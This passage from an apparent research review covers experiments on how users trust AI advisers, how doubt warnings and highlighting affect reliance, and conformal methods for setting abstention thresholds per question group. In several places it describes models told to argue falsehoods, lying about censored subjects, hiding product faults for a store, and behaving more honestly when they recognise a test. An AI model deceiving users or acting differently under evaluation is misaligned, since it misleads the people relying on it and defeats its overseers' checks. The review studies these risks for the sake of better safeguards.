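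### Spillover between systems

Trust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI agent behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general. They generalised less from one human to others.

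Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found less spillover when the partners were a human and an AI. In their new study, 166 people watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, in some cases with an AI that corrected any mistakes. The researchers combined the results with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. When the human expert made an error, people trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI hardly changed and their trust in the team did not fall significantly. This shows that people can blame the right party, though they had no reason to doubt the AI, and the results don't show that they would judge two AI systems separately, or two tasks done by the same system.

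Whether distrust *should* spread from one system to another depends on what they have in common. Two apps built on the same model are likely to share its gaps in knowledge and its censored subjects, so finding that kind of error in one is a good reason to check the other. But if a store instructs its chatbot to hide a product's fault, a shopper who catches the lie has reason to doubt the store's other product claims, and learns much less about how the same model would answer outside the store's app.

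## Whether feedback and warnings correct users' trust

In several of the carry-over experiments, people learned soon after each answer whether the assistant had been right. Users of a language model seldom find out so quickly, and often never do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much trust depends on such feedback.

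### Advisers with good and bad records

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and did no better than chance. One question was whether a real billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, true or false.

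Over the first four conversations, the adviser established a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the final question | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
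|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, correct half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, took place at different times, so something other than feedback could explain the contrast between them. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without it, the adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people, compared with 38% for the one that had been right every time. This gap could easily be chance, since the two groups had only 97 people in total, but people without feedback showed no sign of trusting the bad adviser less.

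About half the students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the final hint when its source had always been right, and 6% did when its source had always been wrong. People can therefore learn from a source's track record without any discussion, but a conversation with a bad adviser persuaded more of them (21%) than a hint from a bad source did (6%).

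### A good record behind a false answer

The final advice in Experiment 3 was always false. When feedback had confirmed the adviser's perfect record, 67% of people followed that advice and gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Without that feedback, 38% did. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it left them more exposed to one that had been right until then. A user whose model has answered dozens of cookery questions correctly is in a similar position when they first ask about a subject the model misreports.

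In Experiment 1, 61% of people followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. This is more reasonable than it looks. Under the counting rule in the study by Biswas and colleagues, someone who initially trusts a model as if it had got nine out of ten answers right would still give it a 9 in 14 (64%) chance of being right after four more errors. Participants' confidence in their own final answers was equivalent to only about a 60% chance of being right. Still, when there are two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer, which most participants did not do.

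The participants' opinions had changed more than their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated their willingness to follow this adviser in real life at only 2.5. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. They thought honest error (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. A user who mistakes a lie for an error may just ask again, but this catches few lies when the model still has a reason to lie.

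### Why trust began high

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. All 263 American adults who received advice also received feedback. They ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of those with a human, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%.

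After four correct answers, the model's persuasion rate was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase from 83%, though a rate that high had little room to rise. When the model had been right only half the time, the rate was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

The good record may have raised trust a little. In 80% of the first conversations used for comparison, the adviser was arguing for the truth, which is easier to defend, but it did so in only about half of the final ones. Against a fairer starting point, the good record raised the model's success from 74% to 90%. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and a variant of it was not statistically significant.

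The experiments don't establish why people trusted the model so much at first. Of those who talked to it, 94% recognised it as an AI, so they may have brought expectations from using other chatbots. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. High initial trust was fairly sensible. The models could answer the questions correctly when not told to argue for a falsehood, and even confident participants had little basis for judging the advice, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Their mistake was to keep trusting the adviser after it had repeatedly been wrong.

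People noticed some of those errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the model, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had heard only falsehoods trusted it no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

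People resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident in their own answer. Across the four experiments, a true claim was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one for people who were 90% confident, and about 1 point more persuasive for those who were 50% confident. Users are therefore least able to resist false claims on the questions where they most need help. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, although those who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

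### When the truth arrives late or never

Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. Other outcomes have too many causes for the user to learn much from them. A job application, for example, can fail for reasons unrelated to the model that helped write it. On many historical, political and personal questions, no outcome ever shows who was right.

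In the checking rule, a user without feedback has no reason to revise their estimate of the error rate *p*, which probably starts too low for an unreliable model. Underestimating *p* matters most when the loss *L* is large, and large losses often come with decisions that people make rarely. Someone who chooses a cancer treatment or buys a house once can't learn from four bad answers in a row. Users will tend to get feedback on low-stakes questions with quick results, such as whether a recipe worked, and they seem to carry some of the trust they form there over to other tasks.

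Participants in these experiments earned nothing for correct answers, so people might be more careful when their own money or health is at stake. But even careful people can't judge a decision by an outcome that is still years away. For such decisions, designers have tried warning users in advance.

### Doubt in the model's own words

One kind of warning is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…" at the start of an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and picked the questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong.

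In one group, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person. In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but…". First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal version had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. People without the AI answered 74.2% correctly, about the same as the first-person group.

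The table splits people's accuracy by whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
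| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Reliance became somewhat more selective. In the first-person group, expressions of doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong, though Kim and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory. Doubt probably helped by leading people to check. In that group, 34% said they had searched the internet for answers that expressed doubt, compared with 23% for those that didn't. People couldn't have told from the wording alone which answers were wrong, because the researchers attached doubt to right and wrong answers alike.

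If people always reacted as they did here, first-person doubt would raise their accuracy only where more than about 26% of the marked answers were false (3.0 divided by 11.4), and here half were. If a model that is right 95% of the time expressed doubt at random, its users would become slightly less accurate, so the doubt has to be concentrated on its errors.

Developers may also hesitate to add such warnings because they could discourage people from using the system again. People who saw the system express doubt in the first person rated their willingness to reuse it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no such doubt.

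### Stated limitations, subject and tone

A developer can explain a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues did this with an image classifier for skin cancer, not a language model. Their 418 British participants each judged 15 of its predictions, each shown with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. One group had first seen how rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same mole could greatly change the prediction.

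The warned group trusted the predictions more than the group with the least information, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The warning may not have caused this difference, because the warned group also saw example predictions that the low-information group did not. A third group, which saw similar examples but no distorted pictures, gave ratings only about 2 points lower than the warned group, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining the weakness didn't reduce trust, and whether it improved calibration depended on which measure of the system's performance the researchers used as the standard.

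Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, so this result agrees with those of Jones and colleagues. The study measured ratings of trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether people would have acted on fewer wrong predictions.

Features of an answer that aren't intended as warnings also affect reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in *REL-A.I*, which reports three experiments with 50 participants each. Players saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI and gain or lose points, or say they would look the answer up later and score nothing.

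The opening words of a reply affected reliance much more than its subject did. In the experiment on subjects, people relied on 83% to 90% of replies that expressed certainty and 6% to 15% of those that expressed doubt. With the same moderately confident wording, they relied on 58.5% of replies about college mathematics and 49.6% of those about law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as good at calculation. People were thus somewhat selective by subject, but they based this on an assumption about machines in general, which may be wrong for a particular model.

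People also relied on "I'm pretty sure it's…" and similar wording about 5 points more often when the AI usually expressed doubt than when it usually expressed certainty. Users of two products could therefore respond differently to the same phrase, even if it matched the model's accuracy perfectly.

Friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance, but this compares people who thought the friendly AI was more competent with people who thought it was less competent, so it doesn't measure the greeting's effect. Players never saw an answer, so none of these experiments can show whether they would have accepted more true answers or more false ones.

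### Marking doubtful passages or removing them

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single warning at the top gives the reader little information. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested warnings for individual passages on 148 IBM employees. Each employee read four short biographies of obscure people, written by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a particular statement about the person was correct, and they could consult a linked Wikipedia page.

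| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

The labels came from human fact-checkers, so someone who rejected whatever the highlighting marked as doubtful and accepted the rest should have got nearly every judgment right. Readers with that highlighting got only 66% right, less than readers with no highlighting, although the difference was not statistically significant. They also seemed to open the Wikipedia page less often, perhaps because some took the highlighting as a substitute for checking, but this difference could also be due to chance.

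Removing the false parts or making them vague led to significantly better judgments than highlighting them, but not significantly better than leaving the text unmarked. A vague version might say that someone moved abroad in the 1950s instead of to Paris in 1950. Readers of the vague version accepted fewer false statements than readers of the highlighted one, with no clear rise in the rejection of true ones. Their reliance was better placed without being lower overall, since their trust in the AI rose. But the improvement came largely from the text being more accurate, so readers didn't have to get better at spotting errors. With less reliable labels, the same method would also delete true statements, which readers would then be unable to judge.

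### When the model controls the warning

A warning that the model writes itself, or that appears only when its confidence is low, can at best show where the model is unsure. Such warnings can miss errors even when the model is honest, because it may be overconfident. A dishonest model may be confident of the true answer and give a different one, in which case no low-confidence warning appears. If it writes its own warnings, it can leave out any wording that would make the user hesitate.

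Models' false answers about Tibet or Tiananmen Square can sound as certain as their true answers about algebra. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models with a false position to defend made false statements in 94% of conversations and openly gave up the position in only 8%. Users can't rely on a model's explanations either. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of over 200 people, found that they trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct ones.

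In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 50 are false, including 30 honest mistakes and 20 lies. A warning based on the model's confidence marks 70% of the mistakes, 6% of the true answers and none of the lies. The share of false answers falls from 5% overall to about 3% among the 922 unmarked answers, but 20 of the 29 false answers that remain are lies. If the lies all concern one subject, the warning doesn't help users who ask about that subject, and a user who has learned to rely on unmarked answers will accept the lies more readily.

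Warnings based on outside measurement avoid this problem, because a fact-checker compares the answer with evidence, whatever the model believes. A cheaper outside check is a second model from a different developer. On Qwen3-32B's censored subjects, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 90% of false answers and 6% of true ones. At those rates, a second model checking the 1,000 answers in the example would flag 45 false answers, including lies, and 57 true ones. About 44% of the flagged answers would be false, well above the 26% at which first-person doubt starts to help.

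The marks would help only if users acted on them. If users reacted no more strongly than people in Kim and colleagues' study did to first-person doubt, the marks would produce only about two more correct decisions per 1,000 answers. People might react more strongly to warnings they had found accurate, but the readers who received accurate highlighting in Do and Geyer's study made poor use of it. None of these experiments compares a model's own warnings with outside ones on the same answers, so the case for outside measurement depends mainly on what each kind of warning can detect.

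An outside tester could also publish a model's error rate. Ventura and colleagues told participants how accurate their classifier was overall, but people's ratings didn't simply follow that number. Ventura and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people often gave more weight to the accuracy they observed than to the accuracy they had read about. A published rate might therefore do little to correct the impression left by a run of good answers, and an overall rate wouldn't reveal that the model lies about a particular subject.

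Withholding the marked answers would require nothing from users. In the example with the second model, it would cut the false answers users see from 50 to 5, but they would also lose 57 true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer, which varies by kind of question.

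## Setting a separate threshold for each kind of question

In selective prediction, a developer automatically scores the model's confidence in each answer and shows only the answers that pass a threshold. But a threshold that works for cooking may let through too many errors on tax law. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting a threshold for each group of questions, with the aim of keeping the error rate within a set limit in every group at once.

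### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a selective system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example that shows why both matter. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, the first gives about 50 true answers and less than one false one, and the second gives 720 true and 80 false. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at recognising its own errors, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

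A fair comparison needs the whole risk-coverage curve. To draw it, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, then plots the error rate among the top 5%, the top 10% and so on. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve starts near zero and climbs to the model's overall error rate. If the two are unrelated, the curve is flat, and abstaining reduces the number of answers without lowering the error rate.

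Even a perfect confidence signal can't avoid some abstention. Suppose a share *μ* of a model's answers is wrong and the user will accept an error rate of at most *α*. The best possible system withholds only wrong answers. If it withholds a share *x* of all answers, the error rate among the rest is (*μ* − *x*)/(1 − *x*), which falls to *α* when

*x* = (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this limit to Kotte. With a budget of 10%, a model that is wrong 12.6% of the time must abstain on at least 3% of questions, and one that is wrong 56% of the time must abstain on at least 51%.

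The budget depends on the user's stakes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets it at the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, the same ratio as in the checking rule. If abstaining means paying for a $300 check and an error costs $10,000, the budget is 3%. This works better as a ceiling than as a target, because when exactly 3% of the answers are false, errors cost an average of $300 per answer and the system saves nothing compared with checking everything.

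### From confidence scores to thresholds

Salem and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns a probability to each option. Their uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the option the model picks. A probability of 95% gives a score of 0.05 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69, so a low score means high confidence.

The developer then needs a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. The model answers them all, and the developer records each score and whether the answer was right. For ARC Challenge, a benchmark of 1,172 school science questions, Salem and colleagues used a random half for calibration and the other half for testing. They repeated this with 500 random splits.

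The simplest method, choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is within the budget, is too optimistic because some thresholds meet the budget only by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method in simulations with 200 calibration cases and a budget of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials.

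Salem and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit for the error rate at each of 100 candidate thresholds, using a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed. If a threshold lets through 100 answers and 4 are wrong, the bound is 8.9%, which is within a budget of 10%. With 5 wrong answers, the bound is 10.2% and the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate is only half the budget. The method keeps the loosest threshold that passes.

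It does this for every group in a hierarchy. The top level contains all questions, the next groups them by subject, and the last divides each subject into easy, medium and hard questions. Difficulty is based on the model's confidence rather than human judgement, so the "easy" questions are the third on which the model is most confident. The method drops any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions.

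Testing several groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If each of five groups has a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%. The method therefore divides the 5% by the number of groups, which is known as a Bonferroni correction, so each of the five gets 1%. This raises the bound for 4 errors in 100 from 8.9% to 11.2%, so a threshold that lets through 100 answers can now have at most 3 errors.

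The system first applies the threshold for a new question's most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or confidence in the answer is too low to pass, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the answer doesn't pass any group's threshold. The system uses a broader group's threshold only for questions left unanswered at the narrower levels. These questions tend to be harder, so the method calibrates the broader threshold on such leftover questions.

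This fallback can undo the protection for a small group. Suppose the calibration set has only 20 questions about Tibet, too few for a group of their own, and the model answers 8 of them falsely with high confidence. If the broader group has 980 other answers, 30 of them false, its overall error rate is 3.8%. The broader group passes easily, and the system keeps answering questions about Tibet with a 40% error rate. Where a developer suspects that a model misreports a subject, it would be safer to turn off the fallback and have the system abstain on that subject until the subject passes a separate test.

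### What the method promises

Conformal methods use past cases with known answers to set limits for future ones, without assuming anything about how the model works. Their guarantees differ. According to *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, conformal risk control originally limited the expected loss, while a related method called learn-then-test keeps the loss within a limit with a stated probability. Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control, but they aim for a probability of at least 95% that every group's error rate is within the budget.

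The guarantee in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of *all* questions, including those the system doesn't answer. A system that answers only 20% of questions could therefore meet a 5% limit and still be wrong in a quarter of its answers.

The version of the group method that Salem and colleagues tested has a weaker guarantee than they aim for, because it reuses calibration questions at several levels of the hierarchy. Their proof therefore has to allow for an extra chance of failure, which was usually below 1% but reached 34% in the worst case they measured on ARC. Using separate questions at each level avoids this problem, but it lowered the share of ARC questions answered by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

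### Results with one threshold and with several

Salem and colleagues tested three small open models with an error budget of 10%. The table shows the results on ARC when the calibration and test questions had the same mix of difficulty.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Coverage, one threshold | Trials over budget, one threshold | Coverage, group method | Trials over budget, group method |
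|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

The group method never went over budget for Qwen or Llama, but the share of questions it answered was 37 percentage points lower for Qwen and 22 points lower for Llama. Salem and colleagues note that the true failure rate could still be about 0.6% after 500 trials without a failure. It could be higher still on new questions, because every trial reshuffled the same 1,172 questions.

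The single threshold exceeded the limit in about twice the promised 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already allows for sample size. A more likely cause is that the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest that passes, which favours thresholds that passed by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) handles this in its proof by dividing the permitted 5% among the candidate thresholds as well. Random variation among the test questions would also push some trials over the limit.

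A single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. It went over budget in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma.

Suppose, for example, that with a single threshold a model answers the same share of easy, medium and hard questions, and its error rates are 1%, 6% and 17%. With equal numbers of each kind, the average error rate is 8%, which is within budget. With the harder mix, it is 10.7%. The threshold was too loose for hard questions in both cases, but the low error rate on easy questions kept the first average within budget.

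With a separate threshold for each of the three difficulty levels, and no correction or fallback, Qwen and Llama never went over budget in the harder mix, while Gemma did in 11% of trials. Because difficulty was based on the same score as the threshold, Salem and colleagues repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model's confidence. A single threshold then failed in 31% to 39% of trials and separate thresholds in 2% to 7%, so the problem wasn't caused by how they had first defined difficulty.

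MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, was too difficult for these models. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of its questions wrong, and under the group method they answered essentially none. By the formula, a perfect confidence signal would have let them answer almost half, so they abstained partly because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Llama answered 2.7% of the questions, and its worst group still exceeded the budget by an average of 1.4 points.

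### Whether the groups or the caution helped

The group method may have made fewer errors only because it answered fewer questions. To find out, Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until it answered as many questions as the group method did. With the original mix, the worst difficulty group then went over budget in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, compared with 1.0% and 2.2% under the group method. With the harder mix, the two methods gave the same results for both models. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The group method is still useful because it shows what share of questions to answer, which a developer with a single threshold wouldn't know.

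However, ARC was a poor test of whether separate thresholds help. The version Salem and colleagues used has no subject labels, so the only real groups were difficulty levels defined by the model's own confidence. Cutting a list ranked by confidence into thirds and choosing a cutoff in each is nearly the same as moving one cutoff along the whole list.

Separate thresholds should matter more when the same confidence means different things in different groups. Zhou and Wang found this in software that detects AI-generated images. When they set a single threshold with an error limit of 20%, the error rate among images the software accepted as real ranged from 0–2% for two image generators to 23–30% for two others.

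Language models show similar differences. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private questions of four types, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated, was very overconfident about spatial puzzles and exact words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best, was underconfident on all four types. A threshold of 90% stated confidence would therefore give different error rates for different models, and for different questions to the same model.

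Subject groups could be most valuable where a model is dishonest. DeepSeek-R1's confidence may give no sign that it is misreporting a censored subject. But if the calibration set contains enough questions on that subject, with answers from an independent source, the group's error rate will be too high at every threshold. This works even if nobody knows why the answers are wrong, though someone has to think of the subject beforehand.

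The answer key also has to be right. When Salem and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the right/wrong labels in the calibration set, Qwen with a single threshold answered 57% of questions instead of 85%. With 10% changed, it answered 8.5%. Random mistakes make an accurate model look worse, so they lead to more abstention. If the answer key contained the same false beliefs as the model, the model would look more accurate than it is, and a group that should have failed would be certified.

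### How many checks a group needs

The sample size is easiest to work out when every checked answer turns out to be right. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To certify five groups together, the user replaces 0.05 with 0.01. The table shows how many error-free checks each group needs.

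| Error rate to stay below | One group | Five groups together | Twenty groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 57 |
| 3% | 99 | 152 | 197 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 597 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 15,349 | 19,969 |

The correction for several groups is fairly small, raising the number of checks per group by about half for five groups and doubling it for twenty. Most of the work comes from repeating the checks in every group. At the 3% level, five groups need 760 checks in total, and twenty need 3,940.

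Showing that a group of questions is safe to use unchecked costs much more when the stakes are high. It takes about three divided by *c*/*L* checks, and each one costs *c*, so the total is about 3*L*, or three times the cost of a single error, whatever the price of a check. When an error costs $1 million, the total is about $3 million (the 0.03% row, at $300 a check). This can make sense for a developer or a hospital with many thousands of similar questions, but rarely for one person.

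A reliable model can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 1%, well below the 3% threshold, the chance of 99 error-free checks is only 37%. The model is more likely to pass if the user takes a larger sample and allows some errors. It passes 53% of the time with 157 checks and one error allowed, and 65% of the time with 208 checks and two errors allowed. The user has to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding checks until the result looks good gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

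These figures assume that the user will rely on every answer in the group, or on every answer above a confidence cutoff fixed in advance. If the user instead chooses the best of 100 cutoffs, correcting for the number tried raises the requirement at the 3% level from 99 error-free answers to 250. With five groups, each group needs 303.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested cutoffs in a fixed order from strictest to loosest and stopped at the first failure, so it needed no correction for testing several cutoffs. But one unlucky result at the strict end can stop the search before it reaches a cutoff that would have passed, and this happened in one of the paper's runs. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the main system abstained on every familiar question in five of six runs. The calibration sets were so small that a cutoff could pass only if its observed error rate was below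 about 2% or 3%.

A system that never answers stays within any error limit, so *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum coverage to the guarantee. The system must show that few of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least a set share of questions, or report that it can't certify anything. When the researchers calibrated a system on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and applied it to questions about news articles, it reported that it couldn't certify anything.

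### Familiar and unfamiliar material

All these methods depend on a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a score may do this for one kind of question but not another. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked small open models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. With this score, Qwen2.5-7B could have answered 46% of the questions on ARC while keeping its error rate to 10%, but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A simpler score, the total probability the model gave to the words of its answer, was more consistent. With it, the model could have answered 33% of the questions on ARC and 12% on TruthfulQA.

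When TinyLlama, a very small model, rated its own answers on TruthfulQA, it did worse than chance: given one right answer and one wrong one, it was more confident in the wrong one about 64% of the time. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but not a fluent falsehood. This is only an interpretation, since the two benchmarks differ in many ways, but it makes sense that a model that has learned a misconception would also rate it as correct when checking its answer.

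In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick out the people, organisations and places named in American financial filings. They then tested the models on increasingly unfamiliar text, from other filings to financial news to tweets on general topics. The table gives results for the smallest Qwen model, with a sentence counted as wrong if the model made at least one mistake in it.

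| Material | Sentences wrong with no abstention | Effect of keeping only the most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | 34.3% | Below 2% wrong when it answered 40% of sentences |
| Financial news | 58.8% | Roughly 15% to 25% wrong at low coverage |
| General tweets | About 95% | No usefully large set with few errors |

The failure on tweets came mainly from the model's lack of knowledge about the material, not from the confidence score. Because 95% of sentences were wrong, even a perfect score could keep only 5.6% of them if at most 10% of those kept were allowed to be wrong.

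The best score also changed with the material. On filings, the probability of the model's whole output was the best guide to errors, but on tweets the probability of just the extracted names was better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the output format so well that its brackets and labels kept the overall probability high even when the names were wrong. Another score, how often the model gave the same name when asked five times, was better calibrated overall. But on news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement were less accurate than those with somewhat lower agreement. A developer who picked the best score on filings and set a strict threshold could therefore have got worse results than expected on other material.

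Saeed and colleagues found the same weakness in models that choose from a list of options, such as when sorting customers' messages to a bank. On the two least familiar tasks, one of them with 77 options, the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. In 27 tests, three on each of nine kinds of unfamiliar material, thresholds with a 10% error budget exceeded it 3 to 6 times when the score combined several signs of uncertainty. When the score was just the probability of the model's top option, the smaller model exceeded the budget 15 times.

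Zheng and colleagues recommend detecting unfamiliar material first and applying confidence thresholds only to the rest. Saeed and colleagues tried something similar, using a stricter threshold for inputs far from the calibration data, but it made little difference. Distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance, because some unfamiliar tasks were easy and some familiar-looking questions were hard. Using the stricter threshold for every input worked better, with only 2 or 3 of 27 tests over budget. The researchers noticed this after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

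### When calibration questions differ from real ones

The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and only chance determines which are which. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists some ways this can fail. The developer may have picked the calibration questions by hand, the model may have changed since calibration, or someone may choose questions to exploit the system's weaknesses.

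Even a small change in how a model is used can make its threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7% to 20%, twice the allowed rate. Recalibration brought it back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Asking Llama and Gemma to reason first made them *more* accurate, so a developer can't predict the direction of the effect from another model. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a threshold with a 5% error target gave 14.8% error when the researchers calibrated it on arithmetic and used it on school maths word problems. When they calibrated it on the word problems and used it on arithmetic, the error rate was 5.1%.

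Recalibrating with questions from the material in use can fix this. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC, 25 ARC questions weren't enough to certify any threshold, because even 25 error-free answers leave an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate. With 50 questions, Llama could answer 28% of the test set, and with 500 it could answer 70%, about as many as with a full calibration.

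Errors are harder to control in groups missing from the calibration set. In simulations, Zhou and Wang calibrated thresholds on three groups and tested them on three others. The error rate exceeded the budget in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when calibration and testing both included all six groups. Using the strictest threshold from any known group mostly fixed this, but with a 10% error budget it cut the share of questions answered from 62% to 2%, so a developer who wants protection against unknown subjects may have to give up nearly all the answers.

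A model's honesty can also change between calibration and use, even if the questions stay the same. If a developer calibrates a chatbot with neutral instructions and a store then tells it to hide a product's faults, the old thresholds don't apply to the answers shoppers get. Thresholds also don't carry over to normal use if the model was more honest during calibration because it recognised the questions as a test.

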